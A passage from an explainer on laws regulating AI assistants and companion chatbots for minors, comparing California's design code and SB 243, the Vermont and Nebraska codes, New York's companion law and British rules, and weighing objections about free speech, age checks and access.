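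Lawyers and campaigners emphasise different parts of the ruling. Cooley's *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026) says that several of the act's most consequential provisions remain blocked. *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech’s Campaign for Broad Immunity* (2026), by EPIC, a privacy group that supported the state in court, welcomes the ruling as a rebuke to NetChoice's sweeping lawsuits. *Injunction on California AADC Partially Vacated*, a note by the law firm Wiley, says the provisions expected to be able to take effect from 2 April include those on default settings. There was no sign of a further ruling on the act by early December.

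The provision on default settings seems to have survived partly because NetChoice did not challenge it separately in this round. It may still be vulnerable, since its exception depends on the "best interests of children", a phrase the judges found unclear in the neighbouring rules. The provision governs only privacy settings. If Maya lived in California, she could expect the assistant to leave her data alone by default, as in Britain, but she could not use the act to remove the button.

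### How Vermont and Nebraska drafted around the problem

Vermont and Nebraska passed design codes in 2025, while California's was blocked. Nebraska's took effect on 1 January 2026, and Vermont's is due to follow on 1 January 2027. Both states are outside the Ninth Circuit, so their courts need not follow its reasoning, but their lawmakers clearly tried to avoid California's problems.

Vermont's act requires companies to make sure their use of minors' data and the design of their services do not cause reasonably foreseeable emotional distress, compulsive use or discrimination. Compulsive use means repeated use that materially disrupts an activity such as sleeping, eating or learning. This is more precise than "materially detrimental", though "emotional distress" leaves room for the same argument about hurt feelings. To avoid the free-speech objection, the act provides that the content a minor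 views cannot by itself establish any of these harms, and that companies do not have to stop minors from seeing anything. The act also does not require risk reports, the part of California's act that fared worst in court.

Vermont also lists specific defaults, whereas California called for "a high level of privacy". For example, unless a minor chooses otherwise, services must not show the minor's account to adults, let unknown adults message the minor, or send the minor push notifications. They also may not offer a single setting that loosens all the defaults at once. The list does not include AI assistants, but the attorney general can make rules against designs that impair users' autonomy or choice, and could try to use that power to cover an assistant that users cannot refuse.

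Nebraska's act concentrates on design features that increase how often or how long minors use a service, such as infinite scroll, push alerts and rewards for frequent visits. Companies must give minors tools to limit these features and set the tools to the most protective option by default. The duties mainly cover users the company knows are minors, which reduces the need for age checks. An AI assistant that cannot be turned off is not one of the named examples, but the state could argue that it increases minors' activity on the app. Of the three American codes, Nebraska's is the easiest to apply to a feature without first finding a misuse of data, although a company would say its assistant answers questions and does not prolong visits.

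### Laws aimed at chatbots

California's SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026, was among the first state laws to set rules for minors' conversations with chatbots. It covers companion chatbots, AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by keeping up a relationship over many conversations. Companies must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. When a company knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind the user by default at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit images and suggestions. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 for each one.

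It is uncertain whether SB 243 covers Meta AI or My AI. The law excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical help, and neither assistant is limited to those. Meta could argue that its assistant is for getting answers, not companionship. But the legal test is whether the system can meet social needs, and a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations and that teenagers talk to about their feelings probably can. Snap would find this harder to argue because My AI appears as a friend.

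New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, applies to users of all ages and defines companions more narrowly. It covers only systems that remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted questions about the user's emotions and keep up a dialogue on personal matters. Legislators in many other American states introduced companion-chatbot bills in 2026, often with the same provisions as SB 243.

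| Law or plan | Main requirement | Off switch or opt-in? | Covers a general assistant in a social app? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 (2025) | Disclosure, break reminders and a procedure for suicidal users | Neither | Arguably |
| New York's companion law (2025) | Reminders that the chatbot is not human, and referral to crisis services | Neither | Probably not |
| British rules on breaks (planned, 2026) | Compulsory breaks and no sexual role-play for under-18s | Neither | Probably |
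| British illegal-content duties (consultation, 2026) | Assessing and reducing the risk of illegal content | Neither | Often already does |
| California's SB 976, on feeds (2024) | A parent's consent before minors get algorithmic feeds | Opt-in, by the parent | No |

The last row shows that American lawmakers have written an opt-in rule for a default-on feature, but the rule covers feeds. SB 976 has also fared better in court than the design code. In September 2025, the Ninth Circuit rejected most of NetChoice's challenge to SB 976. Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law* reports that in August 2026 a federal judge told Meta, Google and TikTok that algorithms predicting what users will find interesting are not protected speech.

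### The objections

The free-speech objection is stronger for chatbots than for feeds, because a chatbot writes sentences and a feed only orders them. The objection is weaker against a rule requiring an off switch, because a court would have less reason to call that rule content-based. Such a rule would also avoid the vagueness that defeated California's dark-pattern ban, since companies would not have to predict which designs might harm a child. They would still have to know which features count as an assistant, which is hard to define.

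Laws that make a teenager get a parent's permission raise a more serious free-speech problem, because they restrict the teenager's access to information. Even so, in June 2026 a federal appeals court sided with Ohio over a social media law that restricts minors. On the technology blog Techdirt, Mike Masnick accused the court of accepting a moral panic and ignoring evidence that the picture is more complicated. An opt-in that the teenager controls would avoid most of this dispute and suit the parts of the British code that recognise children's growing ability to decide for themselves.

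Age checks are a problem for any rule that protects only minors. The ICO warns that asking for identity documents may exclude children and some adults who have none. It also says a company should not use an age check that creates more risk than the processing it is meant to make safe. Checks are also easy to evade. DSIT cites research by Internet Matters, a British charity, in which 32% of children admitted getting past one, most often by entering a false date of birth. The simplest answer, which California's act and the British code both offer, is to protect every user in the same way. An off switch for everyone needs no age check and would also benefit adults who dislike the button.

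The last objection is that restrictions take useful tools away from teenagers. On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill that would have kept companion chatbots from minors if the chatbots were foreseeably capable of certain harms. He feared that it could end up banning minors from such products altogether. Respondents to the British consultation also described benefits for learning and creativity. Going by Ofcom's November survey, most British children already use such tools, and a ban would disrupt that.

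This is a good argument against bans but a weaker one against an assistant that is off by default, since teenagers could still turn it on. Britain's compulsory breaks are arguably the more awkward compromise, because they will interrupt teenagers who are using the assistant to revise without helping those who never wanted it.
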